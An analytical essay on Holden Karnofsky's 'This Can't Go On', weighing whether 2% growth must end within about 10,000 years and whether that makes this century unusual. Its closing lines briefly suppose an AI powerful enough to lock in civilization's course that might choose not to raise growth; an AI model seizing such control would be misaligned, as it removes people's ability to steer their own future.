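# Karnofsky's "This Can't Go On": whether present growth rates show that we live in an unusual era

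## Karnofsky's argument and the calculation behind it

Holden Karnofsky's August 2021 essay *This Can't Go On* argues that the world economy can't keep growing at its present pace for even another 10,000 years, because it would outgrow the supply of atoms in the galaxy. The economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, and most people expect that to continue. Karnofsky concludes that the present is an unusual and unstable time, likely to end in stagnation, explosion or collapse.

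Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on global health, pandemics and the risks of AI. He has since joined the AI company Anthropic. He works on its policy for handling more capable systems, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. According to his Carnegie Endowment biography, he is married to Anthropic's president.

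The essay is part of *Most important century*, an eleven-post series on Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. In the series roadmap, he argues that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, most likely because advanced AI would bring explosive growth and then a stable civilization spread across the galaxy. In 2021 he put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The earlier posts concern where civilization might end up, whether in 100 years or 100,000. With this essay he begins the case that this century is special, and not only the era. The essay's case doesn't use forecasts about AI, but it is meant to make readers more open to them. Karnofsky argues later that if the century already looks strange on a plain growth chart, claims about AI arriving in it shouldn't face too high a burden of proof.

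### Real growth and compounding

Growth here means real growth, the yearly percentage rise in an economy's output after removing inflation. In *What is Economic Growth?*, an explainer on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines an island where ten people produce only rice and beans, worth $200,000 in a year. The next year the island has twelve people, the price of a serving has risen from $10 to $15, and output is worth $360,000. Output in dollars grew by a factor of 1.8 and prices by a factor of 1.5. Since 1.8 / 1.5 = 1.2, real growth is 20%.

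All of the island's growth came from the two extra people, so nobody there eats any better. In real economies, growth is a mixture of more people and more output per person. The official figures also cover only what people pay for, so they leave out free entertainment that carries no advertising.

An economy that grows at a yearly rate g will be (1 + g)^t times its present size after t years. Turned around, the time it needs to grow by a factor F is

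t = ln F / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With F = 2 and g = 0.02 the answer is 35 years, the doubling time at 2%. That sounds leisurely, but doublings multiply. Ten of them, or 350 years, make the economy about a thousand times larger, and twenty make it a million times larger.

### Two charts and three futures

Karnofsky charts the history of the world economy twice, using the same data. Both charts have a logarithmic vertical axis, so constant growth appears as a straight line and accelerating growth as a steepening one. One chart starts in 1950. Its line is close to straight, and a single dotted line extends it into the future. Karnofsky calls the outlook that goes with this chart "Business As Usual". The other chart starts in 5000 BC. Its line is jagged, gets steeper over time and ends nearly vertical, and the entire 1950 chart fits inside that last stretch. Several dotted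 lines extend from the end in different directions. Karnofsky drew these roughly to suggest possibilities and did not take them from a model.

Karnofsky uses "stagnation" to mean a future in which growth slows and effectively stops, leaving people to divide up an economy of fixed size. "Explosion" means that growth accelerates to about ten times today's rate or more. His examples go much further, to an economy that doubles every year, week or hour once some technology can copy human minds or do their work. "Collapse" means a catastrophe, such as human extinction, after which growth never returns to today's level.

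He allows that something else might happen. He doubts that stagnation is the most likely outcome, because the long chart shows growth speeding up, and a curve his colleague David Roodman fitted to this history reaches infinity within the century.

### The argument step by step

Karnofsky does not number his steps, but they come apart into four premises and two conclusions:

1. Growth of about 2% a year is recent. It began a couple of centuries ago.
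2. At 2% a year, compounding makes the world economy about 3×10^70 times larger in 8,200 years.
3. People can reach only a limited amount of matter in that time, fewer than 10^70 atoms.
4. Value per atom, the output that an economy obtains on average from each atom available to it, also has a limit.
5. So 2% growth must end within about 10,000 years.
6. So our time is unusual.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check. In *This could be the most important century*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts growth at under 0.1% a year for the first 99% of human history and at over 2% since about 1800. Even without historical data, we can calculate that growth can't have been 2% for long. Gross world product, the total value of goods and services that the world produces in a year, is about $100 trillion in 2020 dollars. If it had grown at 2% a year for the last thousand years, it would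 have started at about $250,000 for the whole world, which had several hundred million people.

Karnofsky believes science and technology follow much the same pattern, though he admits they can't be charted as simply. His evidence is *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, a history of inventions and discoveries that begins in 4 million BC and devotes 553 of its 654 pages to the years after 1500. He concedes that reference works may be biased toward the recent past, and a page count is a loose measure of progress, but the growth figures are enough to support premise 1 without it.

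The word "must" in step 5 is stronger than most of what Karnofsky writes. He grants that some future technology might support several of today's civilizations on each atom, but he "wouldn't exactly bet" on it and finds it "much more likely" that new insights, innovations and resources will run out. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called growth at the current rate beyond another 8,200 years "almost impossible to imagine". These are judgements of likelihood, and the argument relies on them in premise 4, which critics dispute. Step 6 also needs a comparison with other periods, and Karnofsky's is that this century will probably rank among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time.

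### How long the atoms last

To count the atoms, Karnofsky takes the highest estimate he found for the mass of the Milky Way, 4.5×10^12 times the mass of the Sun. The Sun's mass is about 2×10^30 kg, which puts the galaxy's at about 9×10^42 kg. He then treats all of it as hydrogen, the lightest atom, with a mass of about 1.67×10^-27 kg, so that the count errs on the high side:

9×10^42 kg / 1.67×10^-27 kg per atom ≈ 5.4×10^69 atoms

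With that number as F and g = 0.02, the formula gives a t of about 8,100 years. At that point the economy would need to get as much value from each atom in the galaxy as the whole world produces today. By year 8,200, it would need about six times as much.

Karnofsky's 2% growth rate is deliberately low. World output grows faster, and a higher rate would bring the limit closer. But part of world growth comes from poorer countries adopting what richer ones already have, and that part ends once they have caught up. Karnofsky wanted the rate for the most developed economies. By his calculation, US output grew 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020 and 2.05% a year from 2015 to 2020, so he settled on 2%.

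The same formula covers other rates:

| Growth | Doubling time | Time until the economy equals one of today's world economies per atom | Time gained if the limit is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 70 years | 16,100 years | 231 years |
| 2% a year | 35 years | 8,100 years | 116 years |
| 3% a year | 23 years | 5,400 years | 78 years |
| 100% a year | 1 year | 232 years | 3.3 years |
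| 100% a month | 1 month | 19 years | 3.3 months |

The last column shows why the argument can hold even if the estimates are very bad. Each extra factor of ten in the limit adds only about 116 years of growth at 2%. If Karnofsky's count of atoms were a million times too low, growth could go on for another 700 years. To sustain 2% growth for 10,000 years, the economy would have to become 10^86 times larger than today's, or about 2×10^16 present world economies per atom. The 80,000 Hours summary gives a figure of only one per atom at 10,000 years, which understates the case considerably. The limit could therefore be much higher than Karnofsky estimates, and 2% growth would still reach it within the 10,000 years used in step 5.

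The result is more sensitive to the growth rate. At anything below about 1.6% a year, the economy takes more than 10,000 years to grow to the equivalent of one present world economy per atom. The calculation therefore counts against 2% growth in particular, and much slower growth could last a good deal longer.

Karnofsky's limit on matter is also generous. He says that nobody could leave the galaxy within 8,200 years, but he counts every atom inside it as available. A ship moving at the speed of light would cover only 8,200 light-years in that time, and light needs at least 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, as the physicist Tom Murphy notes in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). On a flat disc 100,000 light-years wide, a circle with a radius of 8,200 light-years covers less than 3% of the area. If the reachable share of the atoms is about the same, growth would reach the limit about 180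 years earlier, which hardly matters.

The more important limit is how slowly an expanding frontier brings in new matter. A sphere that expands at constant speed has a volume proportional to t³, so after t years its volume is growing at 3/t per year. That rate falls below 2% after 150 years and is 0.3% after a thousand. So even if settlers left in every direction at the speed of light, through space of uniform density, new matter would supply a shrinking part of a 2% growth rate, and the rest would have to come from growth in value per atom.

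### Hanson's version and Murphy's

Karnofsky based his calculation on one in *Limits To Growth*, which the economist Robin Hanson published on the blog Overcoming Bias in September 2009. Hanson was responding to the economist Bryan Caplan, who saw no reason why growth inside simulated worlds could not continue forever. Hanson made the same two points as premises 3 and 4. He argued that the speed of light limits how fast people can gain atoms, and that they will eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange them.

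Hanson assumed faster growth, with the economy doubling every 15 years, or growing about 4.7% a year. Over 10,000 years, it would double 667 times and grow by a factor of about 10^200. He divided that among the roughly 10^70 atoms in the galaxy. Starting from ten billion people, each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, one person living 10^140 times better, or some mix. At Hanson's rate, the economy would exceed one present world economy per atom after about 3,500 years.

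Hanson also tried a much slower case, in which the economy doubles once a century for a million years and so grows by a factor of 10^3010. He concludes that within the next million years, economic growth must fall below the rate at which population could feasibly grow, which is a looser claim than Karnofsky's.

Murphy had run a similar extrapolation on energy in July 2011, in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a post on his blog Do the Math. US energy use had grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. He lowered this to 2.3% to simplify the arithmetic, since that rate gives a factor of ten every century, and started from a world consumption of 12 terawatts. After 275 years, demand would equal the output of 20%-efficient solar panels covering all the land on Earth. Perfect panels over land and sea would meet demand for 400 years, and a shell of perfect panels around the Sun would meet it for about 1,350. The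 galaxy has about 100 billion stars, or eleven more factors of ten, so civilization would need the output of all of them 1,100 years later, roughly 2,500 years after the start.

Karnofsky cites the result as a sign that the limits may come even sooner than he calculated from the number of atoms. He adds that it assumes the average star gives off about as much energy as the Sun, which he had not checked. If that assumption were off by a factor of ten, the date would move by a century.

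Murphy called the assumptions "deeply flawed" on Do the Math and said he used them to show the absurdity of extrapolating. On Earth, heat would stop the growth in energy use long before people ran out of stars to draw on. Nearly all the energy people use turns into waste heat, and in his 2022 paper Murphy calculated that if energy use grew 2.3% a year, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

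None of this by itself limits economic value. Output equals energy use multiplied by the value that the economy gets from each unit of energy, so when growth rates are small, output grows at roughly the sum of the two rates. In Murphy's figures, energy use has grown by roughly 2% a year while the energy needed per dollar of output has fallen by about 1% a year, which together give world growth of about 3%. If energy use stopped rising and the other trend held, output would still grow by about 1% a year. An LED lamp, for example, gives around ten times as much light per watt as an incandescent bulb, so people can have more light without more power. Murphy thinks that this decoupling of value from energy will end too, but he needs separate arguments about efficiency and prices to show it, because the number of stars limits only the supply of energy.

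Karnofsky's count of atoms has the same gap. Output is also the number of atoms multiplied by value per atom, and premise 3 limits only the number of atoms. If value per atom could rise by 2% a year forever, the economy could keep growing at that rate with no new matter.

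## Whether the value obtained from each atom has a limit

The main objection to premise 4 is that economies produce value, and value need not be proportional to matter. Caplan raised it before Karnofsky's essay, writing on the economics blog Econlib in September 2009 that "Economics is about value, not matter". He expected working virtual reality within a century, which could let everyone preside over a private utopia while growth continued at 1% or even 10% a year. He doubted that computing power would limit this, since few people would care whether a simulation was accurate at the microscopic level.

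Some of Karnofsky's readers made the same objection with more everyday examples. A programmer who sells a better algorithm increases economic output by whatever customers will pay for it, and an algorithm that replaces a slower one may use fewer atoms and less power. Email replaced most letters and the paper they were written on. A megabyte of computer memory cost about $100 in 1990 and $0.003 in 2020.

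Value per atom can rise a long way. But people can replace letters with email only once, and 2% growth would need a comparable improvement every few years for thousands of years. Virtual worlds run on matter. As Rolf Andreassen commented under Caplan's post, the Earth's mass and the sunlight it receives can support only a limited number of them, though this doesn't limit how much people might value each one.

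### Hanson's dice and Caplan's god

Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias was about how much one person could value a life. He thought it physically impossible for an atom to support 10^140 people, so the other way to reach his total was for one person to live 10^140 times better. Someone with a standard of living 10^140 times subsistence could buy a subsistence living with 10^-140 of their income. Hanson tried to convey how good such a life would have to be by asking what risks a person would take to get it.

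To do this, Hanson needed a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that a person prefers the gamble with the highest average number. He assumed that utility rises with the square root of income. A person at subsistence can either move to today's world average, about twenty times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and live 10^140 times better if every die comes up 1. The dice have an average utility of 10, which is the square root of 10^140 multiplied by the 10^-69 chance of winning, while the world average has a utility of only about 4.5, the square root of 20. Under this function the person should roll the dice, but Hanson couldn't think of any experience for which a human being would take that gamble.

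In a second Econlib post, Caplan answered by imagining a universe that contains only one person and a very good virtual reality machine. Inside the machine, the person is a god who can make anything happen by thinking it. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely greater than ours. Hanson replied that the man doesn't value playing god infinitely unless he would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of it, or for an arbitrarily short spell of it. Jordan Amdahl, a commenter on Caplan's post, made the same point with a series. If people satisfy their most important wishes first, each further wish adds less value, and an endless list of additions can have a finite sum, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2.

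Nothing in Caplan's universe is scarce, so nothing has a price, and a statistician would put its output at zero.

Hanson's number depends heavily on the curve he chose. With a fourth root in place of the square root, the person would roll about 35 dice. With a logarithm, a common choice in economics, the jump to 10^140 times subsistence is worth ln(10^140) ≈ 322 and the jump to the world average is worth ln 20 ≈ 3. The person would then roll only two dice, for a 1 in 100 chance of an extraordinary life, which doesn't sound absurd.

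### Karnofsky's perfect year

Some readers of Karnofsky's essay found thousands of years of 2% growth obviously impossible, while others saw no obstacle to ever better lives from the same materials. Karnofsky answered the second group in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He granted that one person buying a single experience could bring the economy to the required size, if the market valued that experience at $10^85, or about 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. This would not require fitting a civilization into each atom, because all the value would be in the 10^28 atoms of one human body.

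He argued that at such a price, a risk-neutral person (someone who cares only about the average result) would gladly accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, probably all of them would die.

Karnofsky also imagines that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as the whole world's yearly output, and that a "perfect year" is made up entirely of such seconds. He then supposes that for every atom in the galaxy there is one person living this perfect year. He calculates that 2% growth would pass that level after 9,150 years. (He used 3×10^8 seconds in a year, which is ten times too many. The right number gives about 9,010 years.) For growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each of those perfect years would have to become about 20 billion times better.

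Karnofsky doesn't claim to prove this. He thinks an economy of that value would need beings quite unlike us, and that people who understood how to build them would probably approach the limit quickly rather than at a steady 2% a year. That is a reasonable argument about the path of growth, but it assumes that a limit exists.

### Output, welfare and the risk of death

The death gamble has odd implications when applied to real differences in output per person. Output per person in the United States is more than twice that in Greece, so by the gamble's reasoning a Greek should accept a 50% chance of death to move there. Output per person in the Roman Empire was perhaps a fiftieth of modern America's, so an American should accept a 98% chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome.

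Critics of Karnofsky use these cases to separate two assumptions. The first is that welfare rises in proportion to output. Life in modern America is much better than life in Rome, but few people would call it fifty times better. The second is that willingness to risk death rises in proportion to welfare. Even someone who thought American life five times better might refuse a five in six chance of dying to keep it, because death is bad in itself, apart from the loss of a good future.

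Logarithmic utility shows how much the first assumption matters. The fiftyfold rise from Rome to America adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9 units. With a constant population, 8,200 years of 2% growth adds 8,200 × ln 1.02 ≈ 162 units. That is about 41 times the gain from Rome to America, which is enormous but far easier to imagine than a gain of 10^70.

The gamble changes just as much. If utility is zero at subsistence and a person regards death as no worse than that, someone at today's average income, twenty times subsistence, has about 3 units to lose. A life 10^71 times richer would be worth about 166 units. The gamble becomes attractive once the chance of winning exceeds 3/166, or about 1 in 55, though a person who dreads death itself would want better odds. Refusing to gamble at 1 in 10^71 is therefore very weak evidence about whether output could rise that far.

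Karnofsky partly anticipated this. In a footnote he calls risk neutrality an "iffy" assumption, and grants that people might pay an astronomical price for the experience without valuing it 10^71 times as much as their own lives. He kept the gamble because it conveys the scale. But this is a large concession, since the gamble was his main reason for thinking such a price implausible.

Although logarithmic utility makes a vast economy less strange to live in, people would still have to produce about 10^70 times as much as today.

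### Information and arrangements

The value obtained from each atom can have a limit without a physical constant that sets it, although critics also find the idea of a limit strange because it seems to require one. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that a finite region with finite energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. If people can rank those states, at least one must be the best, though it is hard to say how good it is.

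The relevant physics is the Bekenstein bound, the upper limit on the information that a region of given size and energy can hold:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

Here I is the number of bits, R the region's radius, E its energy, ħ the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Roughly, storing more information in a region takes more energy, and enough energy turns the region into a black hole. For a galaxy of 3×10^42 kg with a radius of 50,000 light-years, the formula gives about 4×10^106 bits. Sandberg and Manheim get 2.5×10^106.

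If value rises in proportion to the information stored, and today's entire economy uses a single bit, 2% growth would reach the bound in about 12,400 years. One bit is unrealistically low, so it overstates the room for growth. Starting from 10^23 bits, roughly the scale of the world's digital storage, reduces the time to about 9,700 years.

The Bekenstein bound is also far beyond any storage we know how to build. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that turning all the ordinary matter in the galaxy into carbon and storing one bit on each atom would give 9.3×10^66 bits. Even starting from a single bit, 2% annual growth would fill this storage in about 7,800 years. To get near the bound, people would have to convert the galaxy's mass into light and keep it circulating across the whole galaxy. On this assumption about value, Karnofsky's conclusion seems to hold.

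But value might rise with the number of possible arrangements. A store of n bits can be in 2^n states, so each extra bit doubles the number of states. If so, an economy that doubles every 35 years would need only one more bit per doubling, and the galaxy's storage capacity would last for about 10^108 years, too long for physical limits to matter here.

However, a large number of possible arrangements doesn't imply that any of them is very valuable. A pack of 52 cards has about 8×10^67 possible orders, and hardly anyone would pay more for one than for another. A computer with ten times the memory can serve about ten times as many users, though the number of states it can be in grows by a vastly larger factor. Extra information is also often worth less than the information that came before it.

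Those who expect growth to continue can answer that people don't need to try every arrangement, only to find one each year that is 2% better than the last. Nobody has shown that this is impossible, or given much reason to expect it to continue for 10,000 years. If someone did find a small pattern far better than the rest, others would copy it, and total value would then rise only with the number of copies.

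### Sandberg and Manheim's scenarios

Sandberg and Manheim also put prices on a fully used galaxy. They ask what average return people would earn over the next 100,000 years if they invested everything humanity will ever produce, which they value at $50 quadrillion. (Discounting $100 trillion a year at 2% gives $5 quadrillion, but a factor of ten hardly affects a return over such a period.)

Turning the galaxy into plutonium-239, valued at about $5 per milligram, would yield $1.5×10^49, an average return of 0.075% a year. The other cases turn the galaxy's mass into 4×10^40 people, ignoring the people's need for air, food and gravity. The last column of the table adds how long 2% growth could continue before yearly output reached each level.

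| Yearly output of each person | Average return over 100,000 years | Years of 2% growth to reach that output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.08% | 3,800 |
| Today's gross world product | 0.1% | 4,700 |
| A googol dollars (10^100) | 0.3% | 14,700 |

If people could settle the galaxy in 60,000 years, the average in the googol case would rise to 0.51%. All these rates are far below 2%, and Sandberg and Manheim conclude that current growth cannot last for 100,000 years. However, these averages do not show when 2% growth would end. The economy could grow at 2% for 14,700 years and then stop, and the average over 100,000 years would still be about 0.3%.

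The googol case therefore allows more than 10,000 years of growth at today's rate. After 10,000 years at 2%, total output would be about a googol dollars a year, or $2.5×10^59 for each of the 4×10^40 people. Step 5 holds only if a human-sized mass cannot produce that much.

The Bekenstein formula limits 70 kg within a radius of one meter to about 2×10^45 bits, so each bit would have to yield about $140 trillion a year, more than the whole world produces now. That seems very unlikely, but this is a judgement about what could be valuable, and no law of physics rules out such a yield.

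Sandberg and Manheim go further and call it inescapable that long-run growth will be at most polynomial, because the volume people can reach grows only with the cube of time. This follows if value per unit of matter has a ceiling. They note in their appendix that the largest number a data store can represent doubles with each added bit, which might allow value to grow exponentially for a while, so their conclusion depends heavily on the ceiling.

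### Whether output is comparable across millennia

All these calculations treat the size of the economy as a quantity that we can multiply by 10^70. Karnofsky says he means 2% "really real growth", in which people get 2% more each year of whatever is valuable about today's output, but official statistics measure something else.

An example in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows that measured growth depends on which year's prices are used. An economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, each priced at $1. Then brass becomes ten times cheaper and its output rises to 15 units. At the old prices, total output has grown from $6 to $18, a factor of 3. At the new prices, it has grown from $3.30 to $4.50, a factor of 1.36. Neither answer is wrong, and over a few years the gap between them is usually small. Over decades it can be much larger,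 because some prices fall so far. The essay conservatively estimates that transistors have become a trillion times cheaper since 1960.

Statisticians often compromise by using the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two answers, which is about 2.02 here. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has also chained its figures since 1996, comparing neighboring periods and multiplying the results together.

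One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that output could grow forever through fashion alone. Two goods take turns being fashionable, the fashionable one costs twice as much as the other, and the economy makes only that one. Output doubles at every switch if measured at the new prices, since a $2 good has replaced a $1 good, but it halves if measured at the old prices. US statisticians use the Fisher index, which is the geometric mean of these two ratios, √(2 × 1/2) = 1, so the example produces no growth under their method.

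Other examples are harder to dismiss. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) shows that real GDP is a well-behaved measure when everyone has the same tastes and spends the same share of their budget on each good, whatever the budget's size. In reality, the rich spend a smaller share on food. In one of his models, food production grows 5% a year, but there is a limit to how much satisfaction people can get from food. Someone then invents string quartets, whose supply grows 1% a year. People are better off, but their spending shifts toward quartets and measured growth falls toward 1%. If the quartets later disappear, people have as much food as if nobody had ever invented them, yet measured GDP is lower.

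The opposite can also happen. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Trammell imagines an economy whose only good is horses. As the number of horses goes to infinity, so does measured consumption, but the people in this economy never live as well as a middle-class American.

Measured growth might even continue indefinitely without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending. Suppose a constant number of new goods appears each year, and each one spreads quickly, matures and then loses its share of spending to newer goods. In some models of this kind, measured growth stays positive forever. An official growth rate of 2% could then last 10,000 years without each atom having to support an economy as large as today's world economy.

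Karnofsky set such "fake" growth aside as a debate for another time. That protects step 5, but it means he starts from the official growth rate of 2% and compares it with a limit on "really real" output. We would need another measure to know how fast "really real" output has grown.

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to infer how fast lifetime welfare has grown, including the benefits of new goods, from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. These payments are real-world choices similar to Hanson's and Karnofsky's gambles. Their preliminary baseline for the United States is 2.3% a year from 1940 to 2024, close to the official growth rate, but -0.5% a year from 1980 onward. Changing the assumed interest rate by one percentage point changes the estimate by one percentage point, so it would be unwise to extrapolate the result over a century, let alone eighty centuries.

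## Whether a limit on growth makes the present century unusual

Suppose that 2% growth must end within about 10,000 years. Karnofsky concludes that our time is therefore unusual, but "our time" could mean either the whole era of fast growth, which would be brief compared with the rest of history, or the 21st century, as distinct from later centuries. His series is ultimately about a stronger claim, that this century could be the most important ever. A limit on growth is good evidence that the era is brief, but much weaker evidence for either claim about the century.

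It is also hard to compare the importance of different centuries. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Wild and Wacky Claims of Karnofsky's Most Important Century*, objects that Karnofsky gives no criterion for importance that is independent of facts about this century, so nobody can tell whether another century matters more. Growth rates are easier to compare, since we can at least rank them.

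### One of about 80 centuries

Karnofsky argues that 2% growth could last about 8,200 more years, or 82 centuries. If there can be only about 82 more centuries with growth as fast as today's, this century will probably be among the 80 or so fastest-growing of all time. He mentions in a footnote the exception that the economy could shrink and then grow back. For instance, a disaster that destroyed 99% of output would allow another 230 years of 2% growth.

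The number also depends on how this century turns out. If falling birth rates and slower innovation brought its average growth down to 1%, it would be one of about 160 centuries that could grow that fast. Even 160 is very few compared with the roughly ten million centuries that the Earth should stay habitable, and growth was far slower for nearly all of the past. If civilization lasts anywhere near that long, the era of fast growth will be a tiny part of its history. This part of the argument seems sound if step 5 holds.

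But the calculation treats all 80 centuries alike. If growth is still 2% in the year 5000, people living then can make the same argument about their own century. Karnofsky therefore adds points that don't come from the limit. He notes that the 20th and 21st centuries are the two fastest-growing so far. But if growth stayed steady, every later century would also be among the fastest up to its time. He also argues that the right technology could make this century the fastest ever "by a lot", and that a bad enough catastrophe could make it the last. Each of those possibilities needs its own evidence, separate from the count of atoms.

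### "Call me in a few thousand years"

A reader could accept everything up to step 5 and still expect 2% growth to last through their own lifetime and their grandchildren's. Karnofsky sums up this common reaction in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* as "Call me in a few thousand years I guess?"

Karnofsky answers that he likes to picture himself as an observer who has been alive for billions of years, and to whom a few thousand more are "the blink of an eye". One main reason is that he expects far more people to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations, and he thinks they all matter equally, so he looks for things we can do now that would still affect them, such as reducing the risk of extinction. The other is that he thinks people dismiss wild claims about the future because they see too much stability in how things have been for generations. Walking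 down a street full of cars, with a crane and a plane overhead, he reflects that only the humans of the last hundred years or so have been able to do any of this.

This explains why someone might care about a limit 8,200 years away, but it doesn't bring the limit any closer. The point about stability has some merit, since two centuries of growth are a poor guide to the next eighty years. But it should make us less confident in every forecast for this century, including the dramatic ones. Growth could also continue at its present rate until 2100 without reaching the limit set by the number of atoms.

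Karnofsky has a better reply if growth is already slowing. In his 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he points out that if growth slows from here and never speeds up again, we live at the tail end of the fastest growth there will ever be. This century would then rank much higher than eightieth, but the reason would be the slowdown, and the limit would hardly matter.

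### The hinge of history

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous few centuries that humanity must survive before it can spread through the galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim think that a limit on growth implies a hinge "of a sort". If exponential growth must give way to much slower polynomial growth, as they argue, a transition must happen at some point. Choices made during the fast phase plausibly, though not certainly, change the course of civilization in a way that later choices don't.

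However, they say the transition need not come soon or be related to the recent slowing of growth. It also need not be irreversible. People could still change course drastically after growth slows, for example through a "long reflection", a period devoted to working out what to value. To show that nobody could undo the earlier choices, we would need a separate argument about extinction or lock-in, in which a civilization's values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

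The philosopher William MacAskill uses Karnofsky's calculation in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He counts only the atoms that people could reach in 10,000 years, fewer than 10^67. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the conclusion that we live in an "unusual few centuries of supergrowth" between long periods of stagnation, and that the norms we establish now may shape the next period. The limit on atoms does not by itself support the word "few", because it would allow about 80 centuries of such growth.

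To show that norms can last, Alexander's review notes that Muslims still avoid pork because Muhammad asked them to, and that Confucianism still influences China about two thousand years after it won out over rival schools. But both took hold when the world economy was hardly growing, so they give no reason to think that fast growth makes values easier to shape. MacAskill compares a malleable society to molten glass that later sets. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, criticizes him for offering no measure of malleability and little evidence that our own age is malleable.

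MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, was more skeptical. He measures how influential a time is by how much good someone can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He considers rapid growth the strongest argument that our time is unusually influential. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to encounter one when they are inventing things quickly. Even someone who sees only a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should see at least a 10% chance that we live among the most influential 10,000 years. But he says this gives no reason to think our century is more influential than others in the next few millennia.

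Before we consider growth, each of the Earth's ten million habitable centuries might have a one in ten million chance of being the most influential. If we instead give the era of fast growth a 10% chance of containing that century, and spread it evenly over 82 centuries, ours gets about 1 in 800. By this rough calculation, the limit on growth raises our century's chance more than ten thousand times, but only to about 0.1%. In the interview, Karnofsky says that a lot might follow even from a 0.1% chance, though he isn't sure. He himself thinks there is "a really good chance", based on his forecasts about AI.

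Giving every century an equal chance of being the most influential is an assumption. MacAskill would give later centuries a higher chance, because people keep learning. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have done better to pass any charitable money on to us. On the other hand, if a critical technology or an extinction comes early, later generations have less left to decide. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, finds MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous and criticizes his two main arguments, which are based on learning and on the vast number of people still to come. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that he takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and that AI is now "the really big thing to focus on". His reason was progress in AI, which is separate from any limit on growth.

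### The simmer scenario

Growth could also slow without stopping. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that 2% growth can't last 8,200 years but adds a fourth future to Karnofsky's three. In this "simmer scenario", growth falls to between 0.2% and 0.5% a year and stays there for 25,000 years, the time light takes to reach the nearest other galaxy. After that, people spread to other galaxies and the economy grows with the cube of time. The post argues only that this scenario is plausible, not that it is more likely than the other three.

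The rates follow from compounding. If people have N atoms and need n of them to support one present-day world economy, the highest constant growth rate over 25,000 years is about ln(N/n) / 25,000. The published rates are too low for the galaxy because they match an N of about 10^57, roughly the number of atoms in the solar system, while Karnofsky's count for the galaxy is close to 10^70.

| Matter needed for one present-day world economy | Published rate | Rate with 10^70 atoms |
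|---|---|---|
| One atom | above 0.5% | 0.65% |
| One human body (10^28 atoms) | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| All living human bodies (10^38 atoms) | 0.17% | 0.30% |
| The whole Earth (10^50 atoms) | 0.06% | 0.18% |

The correction helps the scenario. People couldn't reach the whole galaxy in 25,000 years, since Sandberg and Manheim put the far end at least 60,000 years away. But reaching only a quarter of the atoms would lower each rate by less than 0.01 percentage points. In the last row, value per atom never rises above the Earth's present average. So growth of nearly 0.2% doesn't depend on how the dispute over premise 4 is resolved, though it does require settling the galaxy at close to the speed of light.

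Growth also does not have to slow soon. If each atom could support an economy the size of today's world economy, 2% growth could continue for another thousand years and still leave room for growth of 0.59% a year over the following 24,000 years.

Growth is much slower in the later phase. By year 25,000, an economy growing with the cube of time would grow only 0.012% a year and take about 6,500 years to double again. The switch to this phase would cut the growth rate by a factor of between 17 and 42, a sharper drop than from 2% to 0.2%. New matter also wouldn't arrive steadily. Sandberg and Manheim note that the Milky Way's satellite galaxies are small and nearly all within a million light-years, with a gap of about another million before Andromeda, the nearest major galaxy. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1* suggests that trade and specialization might keep exponential growth going anyway, though it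 calls the speed of light an enormous transaction cost.

Whether the simmer scenario is a fourth future or slow stagnation depends on which of Karnofsky's two definitions of stagnation is used. In his summary, stagnation means that growth "slows or ends", which covers the scenario. Later he says that growth will "essentially stop" and that the days of a growing pie will be over. At 0.2% a year, the economy grows by 17% over an 80-year life and doubles every 350 years. That is about twice the growth rate of the agricultural era, so it seems fair to call the scenario a separate future for the first 25,000 years, after which it is effectively stagnation.

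The scenario's claim about lock-in matters more. *This Can Go On, Pt. 1* supposes that 2% growth brings a technology as important as the computer every 50 years. At 0.2% growth, there would be one every 500 years, or about 50 over the scenario's 25,000 years. With that much change, a civilization would be unlikely to keep the same values throughout, and no single century would be decisive.

The figure of 50 years is a guess, according to a footnote. Slow growth may also protect less against lock-in than the argument assumes. The Muslim rule against pork has survived the printing press, the steam engine and the computer. A government that chose which technologies to allow could perhaps stay in power for millennia while the economy grew 0.2% a year. The post answers that an AI powerful enough to lock in the course of civilization could also raise growth, which would turn the simmer scenario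 into an explosion. But an AI or a government that could raise growth might prefer not to.

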